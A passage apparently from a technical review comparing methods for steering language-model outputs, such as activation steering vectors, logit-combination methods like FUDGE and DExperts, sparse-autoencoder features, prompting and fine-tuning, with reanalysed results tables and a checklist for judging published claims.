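| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Someone who tested only the original format would conclude that steering multiplied the ratio by about 100. Each letter stands for each label equally often across the six rows, so averaging over them cancels any fixed preference for a letter. The average effect on meaning is 1.0, which multiplies the ratio by less than 3.

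A larger test also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. The effect followed the letters more than their position in the list, and new symbols weakened it. On Mistral, the effect fell from 4.7 with A, B and C to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers. Qwen was an exception in this test because its answers followed the meaning of the options more than the letters.

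The part of the vector lying in the few directions that most affect the letters' logits made up only 15% of its squared length but kept 96% of the effect on the letters, while the remaining 85% kept 1%. The remainder had little effect of any kind, so removing the first part did not leave a vector that steered well by meaning.

These results may overstate the problem for vectors added at the middle layers, where steering usually works best. When Gao and colleagues added vectors halfway through the layers, the effect on meaning was larger than the effect on letters. On another dataset, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under every reassignment. They had used earlier layers for three of the four models on that dataset, though the prompts and strength also differed. On a third dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the effect on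 letters was larger in three models, while the effect on meaning was again larger in Qwen.

One remedy is to build a vector under each of the six assignments and average the vectors. On NormBank, averaging reduced the models' tendency to follow letters over meaning. The effect fell from 4.62 to 1.26 in the original format, but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the answers were the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected". A researcher who tested only the original format would have wrongly concluded that averaging made the vector worse.

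### Multiple choice and free text

Gao and colleagues also tested the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in Llama 2 Chat. When they swapped A and B in the multiple-choice questions, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94–110% of their effect, so these two vectors did not simply favour a letter. Even so, multiple-choice and free-text tests often led to different conclusions.

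| Vector | Model | Multiple choice | Free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

The multiple-choice numbers use the same logarithmic scale as before, while the free-text numbers are changes in a grade from 0 to 10, measured with the vector at twice the strength. Only the hallucination vector on the 13B model clearly worked in both tests. The sycophancy vector made the 7B model's free-text answers more sycophantic, although it had looked useless in multiple choice. The refusal vector looked successful in multiple choice but had no clear effect on free text. Panickssery and colleagues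 reported that refusal steering did work in free text, and the results differ perhaps partly because the two studies used different judges.

The free-text grades are the median of three LLM judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two people graded 180 of the 918 responses without knowing the model, the strength or the judges' grades, and a third settled large disagreements. The judges' grades correlated with the human ones at 0.93, as closely as the two people's grades did with each other. But the judges and people agreed on the direction of only 10 of the sample's 12 average steering effects. So a judge can grade individual responses well and still be wrong about a small change.

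### Prompts on which steering backfires

Steering may move the answers to some prompts the wrong way even when its average effect is positive. In a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, Braun measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun built a steering vector from 250 pairs of multiple-choice answers and tested it on 500 other questions. On about a third of the questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the other one. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

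Braun's measure counts every decrease, however small, so a share of 50% does not mean that a vector does strong harm on half the questions. A vector with no real effect would also score about 50%, as would one that always favours the letter A, if A is the intended answer half the time. Tan and colleagues, whose study Braun extends, found that preferences for particular answer tokens partly explain the opposite effects.

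Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours would respond reliably. The first is how well the differences between paired examples agree in direction. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but the second average is a third as long as the first because most of each difference cancels out. In Braun's data, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones.

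The second property is $d'$, the measure of separation that *Sweep Less, Steer More* uses to choose a layer. Steering had larger average effects on behaviours with a higher $d'$, and it had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions.

Both properties are easy to check. A poor result on either is a warning, but good results don't establish that the intervention worked, because the evidence is a correlation found in multiple-choice tests on one older model.

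More data or better prompts may not help much when a behaviour is hard to steer reliably. For most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs pointed in nearly the same direction as one from 500. Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, but with every kind, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29–43% of questions, and the same behaviours tended to be difficult to steer. The comparison may favour one kind of prompt, because all the tests used its format.

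### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Comparing methods by their published scores adds another source of error, since each paper tends to use its own prompts and classifier. Lorandi and Belz reran 12 systems under common conditions in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (May 2026). Of the 44 papers they found on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, only ten came with public code and trained models. The 12 systems include GeDi, DExperts, Plug and Play Language Models, and prompting with Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. None of the 12 adds a fixed steering vector to the hidden states.

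Lorandi and Belz gave every system prompts from the same four collections and used the same three random seeds. They also standardised how they extracted the generated text, and averaged the results of three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic. Each system kept its own base model and the settings from its original paper, so the study compares complete systems rather than the control methods alone.

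Eight of the new scores could be compared with published scores for the same prompts. Each score is the percentage of texts that the classifiers judged to have the intended attribute.

| System | Attribute | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| Plug and Play | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
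| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five scores fell and three rose, and the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31. The correlation is low largely because DExperts dropped from second to last among the six sentiment systems. Without DExperts, it is about 0.7.

The DExperts score is suspicious because a system with no control over a two-way attribute would score 50%. Another system, Multi CTG, was supposed to control sentiment and topic together. It got the sentiment right in 50.1% of texts, the topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, almost exactly what guessing among two sentiments and four topics would give. Liu and colleagues found clear effects with DExperts, so a fault in the rerun seems more likely than a method that never worked. An unsteered run could have helped settle this, but Lorandi and Belz do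 not report one.

The other rankings depended on the classifier. For sentiment, the leading systems had similar average scores, with 92.6% for Prior CTG, 91.5% for DisCup, 91.2% for GeDi and 90.7% for Llama 2 prompted without examples. GeDi ranked first under two classifiers, at 95.0% and 97.6%. Under the third, which comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, Prior CTG ranked first and GeDi was last of the four, at 81.0%. The fluency ranking also changed considerably when Lorandi and Belz replaced perplexity with a measure that corrects for rare words.

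On the topic test, Prior CTG and GeDi scored about 84%, well ahead of Llama 2 at 55.6%. Plug and Play scored 72.1%, but this number is hard to compare with the others because the method had a matching setting for only one of the four topics, science and technology, which was the easiest for every system. The study had no human graders, and its chat models date from 2023. The study is more useful as evidence that published scores are not comparable than as a guide to choosing a method today.

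### A checklist for published claims

A "no" to one of these questions does not make a claim false, but it limits what the evidence supports.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers also run the unsteered model and a plain request? | The model might have produced the attribute anyway, or a prompt might work as well. |
| Did they choose the layer and strength on other prompts? | The score may be the best of several tries. |
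| Did random vectors or shuffled scores have much less effect, at a similar level of disturbance? | The chosen direction or scores may not be the cause. |
| Did the attribute change steadily over a range of strengths? | The result may depend on one setting. |
| Do separate grades show that the text stayed fluent and relevant? | The attribute may appear in unusable text. |
| Did people check an independent judge, including its verdicts on small changes? | The method may be exploiting the judge's errors. |
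| Does the effect survive new answer letters? | The vector may favour a letter. |
| Does it also appear in free text? | The claim covers only multiple-choice answers. |
| Does the paper give the share of prompts that moved the wrong way? | The average may hide failures. |
| Did competing methods get the same base model, prompts and search for settings? | The ranking may reflect the set-up. |
| Did every baseline score above chance? | A baseline may not have been working. |

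## Direct comparisons of activation steering and logit combination

Few studies test activation steering and logit combination on the same task. In one of the earliest, the researchers ran only the steering method and copied the competing methods' scores from other papers.

### Activation Addition, PREADD and FUDGE

In Activation Addition (2023, revised 2024), Turner and colleagues tested whether a "Love" minus "Hate" vector makes text less toxic. They used 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence beginnings, and scored the continuations with Perspective. PREADD and Air-Decoding both change next-token probabilities. PREADD-S uses one fixed prefix, and PREADD-D picks a prefix to suit each prompt.

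| Method | Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | OPT-6.7B | 0.134 | 8.9 |
| Activation Addition | OPT-6.7B | 0.112 | 13.8 |
| Prompting | OPT-6.7B | 0.200 | 54.3 |
| PREADD-S | OPT-6.7B | 0.134 | 51.7 |
| PREADD-D | OPT-6.7B | 0.122 | 56.6 |
| FUDGE | GPT-2 Medium | 0.128 | 22.1 |
| Air-Decoding | GPT-2 Large | 0.185 | 48.3 |
| No control | Llama 3 8B | 0.114 | 6.3 |
| Activation Addition | Llama 3 8B | 0.108 | 6.7 |

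Activation Addition has the lowest toxicity on OPT, 8% below PREADD-D, and far lower perplexity. But the scores for prompting, PREADD, FUDGE and Air-Decoding come from earlier papers that ran their experiments under different conditions. Turner and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.3, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 30% of the probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, only the first remains. They also penalised tokens that had already appeared often. The earlier papers sampled from the full distribution with no penalty. Turner and colleagues also measured perplexity with a different model, because OpenAI had discontinued the older one.

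The prompting row shows roughly how much this matters. Perplexity is 54.3 with a prompt and 8.9 without, but adding an instruction should not make OPT's text six times as unexpected. Most of that gap probably comes from the sampling and the scoring model, as does most of the gap between Activation Addition and PREADD, so the second gap isn't evidence that steering does less damage. In Pei and colleagues' test, human raters found PREADD's text almost as fluent as uncontrolled text.

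The toxicity comparison has the same problem. A low top-p removes unlikely words, which probably include many slurs, so it may reduce toxicity without any steering. The table has no unsteered score under the other sampling settings, so it doesn't show how much PREADD reduced toxicity. The base model listed for FUDGE is also doubtful, because Pei and colleagues reported the same 0.128 in a comparison built around OPT-6.7B. Turner and colleagues repeated their own test on five samples of prompts and report a significant lead, but repeating the test doesn't correct for the difference in set-up.

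The sentiment task was to continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment, as judged by the classifier SiEBERT. The percentages below are success rates.

| Method | Model | To negative | Perplexity | To positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | OPT | 17.5% | 9.0 | 44.5% | 9.4 |
| Activation Addition | OPT | 43.2% | 24.2 | 56.4% | 21.0 |
| Prompting | OPT | 30.7% | 53.5 | 36.5% | 50.9 |
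| PREADD-S | OPT | 63.1% | 68.4 | 62.4% | 67.1 |
| FUDGE | – | 53.2% | 25.1 | 55.1% | 22.7 |
| No control | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 5.8 | 41.7% | 6.1 |
| Activation Addition | Llama 3 | 26.8% | 8.6 | 66.9% | 15.2 |

Turner and colleagues claim the best result for steering from negative to positive, but they compare Activation Addition's 66.9% on Llama 3 with PREADD's 62.4% on OPT. On OPT, Activation Addition reached 56.4%, below PREADD and about level with FUDGE. For steering from positive to negative, they point out that PREADD's success comes with high perplexity. But FUDGE also beat Activation Addition by 10 points, at nearly the same perplexity.

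A bigger problem is that the two papers' unsteered baselines differ. Pei and colleagues reported that OPT continued 14% of negative reviews positively without control, whereas Turner and colleagues measured 44.5%. Turner and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and tried Pei's sampling settings, but the rate stayed high. Some other difference between the experiments must therefore account for about 30 points, more than Activation Addition gained in any of its four sentiment tests. Relative to each paper's own baseline, PREADD gained 48 points in the negative-to-positive direction and Activation Addition gained 12, although PREADD started lower and had more room to improve.

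The comparison of each steered model with its own unsteered version is still valid. On OPT, the vector lowered toxicity by 16% and raised success in steering sentiment by 26 points toward negative and 12 toward positive. On Llama 3, toxicity fell by 5%, and the sentiment gains were 13 and 25 points, respectively. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 in the sentiment tests. The ranking against PREADD and FUDGE is not valid, and if anything the sentiment results on OPT favour logit combination. Lorandi and Belz's reruns are another reason not to rank methods by copied numbers.

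A vector made from two words also no longer represents activation steering well. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* reports a toxicity test on Llama 3.2 1B in which Activation Addition reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.40% to 1.36%, with a perplexity of 23.3. The paper's own method, A-LQR, reduced it to 0.04%, with a perplexity of 11.9. Neither these methods nor those reported in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) combine next-token scores, so such tests show progress in activation steering but don't compare it with logit combination.

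### Diffusion language models

*DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, May 2026) compared activation steering with adding a bias to token scores, using the same diffusion language models and datasets for both. These models start with a block of masked positions and fill them in over many steps, making the tokens with the highest confidence final at each step.

The method adapts SWAI, but instead of a fixed bonus, the addition depends on the token's score $z(v)$ in the word table:

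$$b(v) = \lambda \cdot \min(8, \max(-8, z(v))).$$

The strength $\lambda$ was 0.7 for LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 0.5 for Dream 7B, so the largest possible bonus is 5.6 for LLaDA and 4 for Dream. Before rescaling, these bonuses multiply a token's probability by about 270 and 55, compared with 4.5 for SWAI's usual bonus. The program adds the bias at every masked position at every step. Because the bias also affects the model's confidence, it influences which positions the model fills first.

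For activation steering, An and Han computed a direction from contrasting prompts and applied it to the hidden states throughout generation. GPT-5 mini then classified each text into one of three reading levels or one of three degrees of politeness. Guessing would be right about a third of the time if the three classes were equally common.

| Method | Reading level: LLaDA | Reading level: Dream | Politeness: LLaDA | Politeness: Dream |
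|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34.9% | 30.5% | 63.2% | 52.6% |
| Activation steering | 40.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
| Bias on token scores | 56.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 60.5% |

Activation steering did worse than prompting in three of the four cases and was near or below chance in most of them. The bias scored highest in all four, by a wide margin on reading level. The bias's 0.8-point lead over prompting on LLaDA's politeness is too small to be meaningful with about 200 texts. Some of the prompting percentages cannot come from exactly 200 texts, the stated sample size, so the methods may not have been tested on the same texts.

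This steering vector appears not to have worked at all. On Dream's reading-level test, its precision, recall and F1 are what they would be if every correct answer belonged to a single level. The text also got worse, with a perplexity of 150, compared with 92 for prompting and 47 for the bias. In a separate toxicity test, the steered text scored 0.184 on Perspective when the target was toxic and 0.201 when it was harmless, the reverse of what was intended. The bias scored 0.244 and 0.146, and prompting 0.393 and 0.124. Prompting also had the best overall accuracy on this test, at 56.5%, compared with 54.0% for the bias and 41.8% for steering.

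A steering vector that damages text without controlling it may have been applied at the wrong layer or strength. An and Han raised $\lambda$ until just before the text became incoherent, and chose the limit of 8 from a sweep on the politeness data. The main text of their paper doesn't describe a similar search for activation steering. Accuracy alone isn't enough to rank these methods, because it kept rising during the sweep after the text had become useless. At a strength of 2, one request rewritten to be polite just repeated "for you" and "please".

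The result only partly carries over to ordinary language models. SWAI's results on Llama showed that a table of word statistics can control reading level in those models too. But in a diffusion model, the same bias applies at many positions at once, and the model can revise its predictions for positions it hasn't filled yet, whereas an ordinary model must continue from each word it has written. Advice on where to add a steering vector, such as in the middle layers, also comes mostly from ordinary models and may not hold for diffusion models. The failure of one vector in a diffusion model is therefore weak evidence about steering in Llama or Gemma.

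### Both families on one ordinary model

*Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues, July 2026) is more informative, because every method in it controlled the same instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B. The goal was to make the model match each user's sensitivity to toxic language. The study used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each user's profile was calculated by averaging the answers' Perspective scores in six categories, such as insult and threat, with more weight on answers the user disliked.

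The activation method starts from a contrastive vector, built from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and adds a correction for each user. The correction shrinks when there is little information about that user. The first of two logit methods resembles FUDGE. It takes the most likely next tokens, scores the text extended by each one with the toxicity classifier Detoxify, and subtracts a penalty:

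$$z'(v) = z(v) - \alpha \sum_{c=1}^{6} s_c\, \tau_c(v),$$

where $s_c$ is the user's sensitivity in category $c$ and $\tau_c(v)$ is the classifier's score. The second uses the DExperts formula, but the expert and anti-expert get their roles from different contexts, chosen to suit the user's most sensitive category, much as in PREADD.

Diaconescu and colleagues measured the distance between each answer and the one the user had liked best as the average difference in the six Perspective scores. They ran 200 prompts three times. The table shows how much each method reduced this distance compared with the uncontrolled model.

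| Method | Reduction | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 47.4% | 7.0 |
| Activation steering | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| Classifier-guided token scores | 33.6% | 8.5 |
| Choosing among finished answers (better of two versions) | 31.2% | 3.9 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 28.9% | 5.2 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 28.4% | 8.6 |

Activation steering and the classifier method are effectively tied, as their averages differ by one point with a standard error of about five. Steering leads the expert method by 5.7 points, with a standard error of about three, which is suggestive but weak evidence from only three runs. The clearest difference is in consistency, since steering's results hardly changed from run to run.

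No method was best on all the secondary measures either. The expert method had the lowest perplexity and kept the most accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but its improvements fell on a user's most sensitive categories hardly more often than chance. Steering and the classifier method targeted those categories better and had moderate perplexity. A general shift toward milder language can reduce the distance for nearly everyone, so a method may do well on the main measure without adapting to the user.

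In one example of the classifier method, the model was asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion. Without control, it wrote about conquests and wars. For a user sensitive to attacks on identity, the penalty changed the scores one token at a time, and the model wrote about compassion and tolerance instead. The difference from that user's preferred answer fell by 94.5%.

The tie is tentative for several reasons. The vector came from PRISM data, while the classifier learned from other data. The classifier, Detoxify, is a ready-made model that was not trained to predict how an unfinished text will end, so a FUDGE classifier trained to do this might do better. The classifier method always took the highest-scoring token, whereas the expert method sampled. Diaconescu and colleagues call for more closely matched decoding settings and describe the study as a comparison of approaches, not a definitive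 ranking. Still, the study does not support the claim that either changing hidden states or changing scores is clearly better for this attribute.

### Two neighbouring methods

LiSeCo, which Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, proposed, is an activation method that uses a classifier as FUDGE does, but inside the model. A linear probe at each layer estimates from the hidden state $x$ how likely the text is to be toxic, for example. If the estimate is above a chosen limit $p$, the program makes the smallest change that brings it down to the limit:

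$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights. Otherwise it leaves the state alone. Suppose $w$ is (0, 2) and $x$ is (1, 1.5). The probe's estimate is then 95%. With a limit of 50%, the change is (0, −1.5), which moves the state to (1, 0) and the estimate to exactly 50%.

LiSeCo guarantees that the probe's estimate stays within the chosen limit, but not that the generated text has the intended property. Lower limits produced fewer toxic or negative continuations from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, but even extreme limits did not eliminate them. Switching from English to Spanish worked best, with an average probability of Spanish between 0.91 and 0.99. When the prompts were computer code, which differed from the probes' training texts, that probability stayed at 0.89 or above for Llama and Mistral but fell to 0.29 for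 Gemma. Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with prompting, Activation Addition and Linear-AcT. They mention FUDGE as a slower alternative but did not test it, so their results do not show whether activation steering or logit combination works better.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) chooses among whole sentences to steer models that write out their reasoning before answering. At each step the model drafts several sentences, a probe predicts from the hidden states how likely each draft is to lead to the wanted behaviour, and the program keeps the best one. The method doesn't change the hidden states or combine logits, but like FUDGE it relies on the probability that the finished text will have the wanted attribute.

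One comparison tested sentence choice against a difference-in-means vector on six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. For each behaviour, it used the strongest steering that spoiled less than an additional 10% of the answers, which is fairer than comparing each method's highest score. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sentence choice had a stronger effect than the vector on three behaviours, a similar effect on one and a slightly weaker effect on two. Perplexity rose in nine of twelve cases with the vector and in one of twelve with sentence choice. Results on Qwen3-14B were similar.

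Sentence choice did less well on the other two models. On gpt-oss-20b, the vector had the stronger effect on three behaviours but broke almost every answer on the other three. The vector also usually had the stronger effect on QwQ-32B. However, Kortukov and colleagues searched only coarsely for the best vector strength. They scaled the vector to the average length of a hidden state and tried multiples of 0.5, so even their weakest steering on DeepSeek added a vector half that long to every new token. If they used the same steps on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller multiple might have avoided some of the failures.

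Their probe trained only on finished answers was much worse at predicting the behaviour from the middle of the reasoning than one trained on all the sentences. The steering vector also came only from finished answers, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the examples rather than from where each method acts.

### Sparse autoencoder features

None of these studies tests SAE features against logit combination. The AxBench scores that accompany DIAL allow an indirect comparison, in which classifier-free guidance scored nearly six times as high as an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. But the two scores cover different sets of concepts, and guidance benefits from a model that already follows instructions well. Discarding weak features would narrow the gap, but the features that passed Arad and colleagues' filter still averaged only about half of guidance's score.

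This is weak evidence about how an SAE feature would compare with DExperts or a FUDGE classifier, especially on a base model. It is also weak evidence about attributes for which nobody can write a good prompt, because guidance would have little to amplify.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Existing comparisons don't separate the effect of where a method acts from the effects of what data it learned from and how carefully it was tuned. An experiment could separate these by giving every method the same labelled texts, for example 1,000 with the target attribute and 1,000 without it.

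The researchers would use these texts to build a difference-in-means vector and a vector trained by gradient descent, and to choose a set of SAE features. They would also use them to train a FUDGE classifier, an expert and an anti-expert, and to compile a SWAI word table. They would apply each of these methods, as well as a plain request and classifier-free guidance, to the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, with identical sampling.

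The attributes should differ in how much they depend on context. Reading level is a good choice for one that depends on it little, because a fixed word table already controls it well. Sentiment in sentences with negation would test strong dependence, since "great" means something different after "not". If steering's advantage comes from later layers adapting a change to the text, it should appear on negated sentiment and not on reading level.

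The researchers would try the same number of settings for each method, say 20, on separate prompts. They would plot success against relevance and fluency over the whole range of strengths, rather than give each method a single score, and would include the usual controls and human checks.

The experiment would need more texts than most of these studies used. A simple test needs about 1,500 texts per method to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65%. Using the same prompts for every method would probably reduce that number.

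The most useful comparison would be between the trained vector and the expert pair. Both learn from examples which words should become more likely, but the vector changes the hidden states, while the expert pair changes the next-token scores. If they performed equally well and the difference-in-means vector did worse, training would matter more than where the method intervenes. If the trained vector did better than the expert pair only on sentences with negation, that would be good evidence for intervening earlier in the network.

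## Steering vectors, sparse features, prompting and fine-tuning compared

Researchers have compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning far more often than with logit combination, but their results conflict. AxBench (2025) ranked prompting first and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) far behind. A reply from May 2026 reports much better results for SAEs, and other studies have found tasks on which steering beats prompting.

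### The AxBench ranking

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of SAE features. This should have favoured SAEs, since every concept had a corresponding feature. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, and the labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions, written by language models, of what each feature responds to. One label is "error messages related to system calls and file operations". The benchmark covers two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

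For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast. The supervised methods learned from these examples. The SAE method added the decoder direction of the labelled feature to the hidden states, without needing any examples. Wu and colleagues then gave the model ten instructions per concept and ran each steering method at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the method's best strength for that concept and scored it on the other five. An LLM judge graded the responses for concept, relevance and fluency, and the scores below are harmonic means of these three grades.

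For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept that told the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place. Wu and colleagues also tested three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and LoRA adds small trainable matrices to them. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns to edit the hidden states along only a few directions.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
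|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, labelled feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
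| SAE, feature chosen from examples | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting and LoReFT were level on the smaller model, and prompting was well ahead on the larger one. Counting a tie as half a win, prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, and the difference in means, another simple baseline, beat it on 58.7%.

The second lead is small because both methods did badly. An average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE responses failed completely on at least one criterion. At least 76% of the difference-in-means responses failed in the same way, as did at least 27% of the 2B model's responses to prompting.

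LoReFT changes hidden states and came second, so the ranking is poor evidence against that approach in general. ReFT-r1, the best method that adds a single vector, trains one direction both to recognise the concept and to make the example responses more likely. DIAL, which trains a small network to edit the hidden states, has since matched prompting on the 9B model. SAE features are at a disadvantage against these methods because their directions were not trained to change the output.

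GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts and example responses and also graded the results. This may have helped the methods that learned from its text, but it is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

### Poor labels or poor features

Wu and colleagues partly blame the SAE labels, because automatic labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. Their detection test measured how often a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. The difference in means was right 94.2% of the time, but the labelled features were right only 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many of the labels probably describe their features badly.

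They then replaced each labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in the example texts. Detection rose to 91.7%, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well therefore does not necessarily steer well, which agrees with Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect a concept and features that produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labels written by people. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen matched these tags to SAE features in Gemma 2 9B for 11 forums, including those on cooking, law and sports.

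1. For every post, record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Predict that a post has a given tag when this share is above a threshold, and compare the predictions with the users' tags. The measure is a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

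They clamped each feature at 20 strengths, generated 20 responses at each strength, and had a judge grade the responses as AxBench does. For several forums, the average score was about the same as LoRA's on AxBench, roughly 0.6. This is three to four times the SAE score that AxBench reports for the same model, but below the score for prompting.

In one of their examples, a model steered with a dinosaur feature and asked for YouTube channel names suggested "Dino Academy" and "Mesozoic Mayhem", which scored 1.5. In another, a model steered with a China feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, wrote a guide to Beijing. That response scored 0 because it didn't answer the question.

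Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one value for all features and present tuning it for each feature as a change. Jørgensen and Hansen did base each choice on more responses, 15 instead of five. Clamping probably didn't cause the improvement either, since Wu and colleagues found that it steered worse than adding the direction. Leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference.

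The choice of concepts is a more likely explanation. Each SAE has about 131,000 features, and the procedure keeps the 50 pairs that match best. A tag such as "baseball" enters the test only if some feature fits it well, so tags without a good feature cannot lower the average. When Wu and colleagues chose features from example texts, they had to find one for every concept on their list.

Wu and colleagues measured how well a feature works when someone picks it by its label, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the best-matched features work. Someone who already has a concept in mind also needs to know how likely a well-matched feature is to exist. Neither study measured this for concepts chosen independently of the SAE.

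The comparison with LoRA is also uncertain, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on theirs. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the Neuronpedia labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen did show that the new pairs helped SAEs in particular, since the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept grade mostly closed.

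The result may not extend beyond Gemma, since steering worked poorly on Llama 3.1 8B with a different collection of SAEs. The paper describes feature steering as controlled damage to the model and suggests that it is more useful for checking what a feature represents than for controlling a deployed product.

### Adding a concept and removing one

In their June 2026 study, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models (Qwen3 at three sizes from 0.6B to 14B, and SmolLM3 3B), but did not include SAEs. They tried to make the models write about 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots, socks and golf, in response to neutral prompts like "Describe a place".

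The steering methods were Inference-Time Intervention, contrastive activation addition and Linear-AcT. The researchers built each one with 400 sentences about the concept and trained LoRA on the same sentences. For prompting, they told the model that the concept was its speciality.

On the base models, whenever a steering method achieved a high concept grade, fluency and relevance fell considerably, often because the text repeated itself. Under Linear-AcT, for instance, SmolLM3 kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the steering methods, contrastive activation addition best balanced concept, fluency and relevance. Steering was less effective on larger models. Prompting and fine-tuning both added the concept more successfully and kept the text more fluent.

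On the instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised the concept grade above the unsteered model's. Most steered texts looked just like unsteered ones, and fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2. Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering.

The high fluency suggests a simpler explanation, that the vectors were too weak for these models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that a strong enough vector determines the output whatever the prompt, so no model can withstand steering at every strength. The study's main text doesn't describe a search for stronger settings on the instruction-tuned models. The results therefore don't show whether a stronger vector would have added the concept or ruined the text first.

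Other instruction-tuned models do respond to steering. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports steering seven of them with a vector for using analogies. Steering raised the combined score by 0.53–0.80 on Gemma 2 and by 0.15 on Llama 3.1. On Qwen 2.5 the score was still rising at the highest strength tested, which is consistent with Qwen models needing stronger steering. Prompting still scored highest, at about 3.8–4.6.

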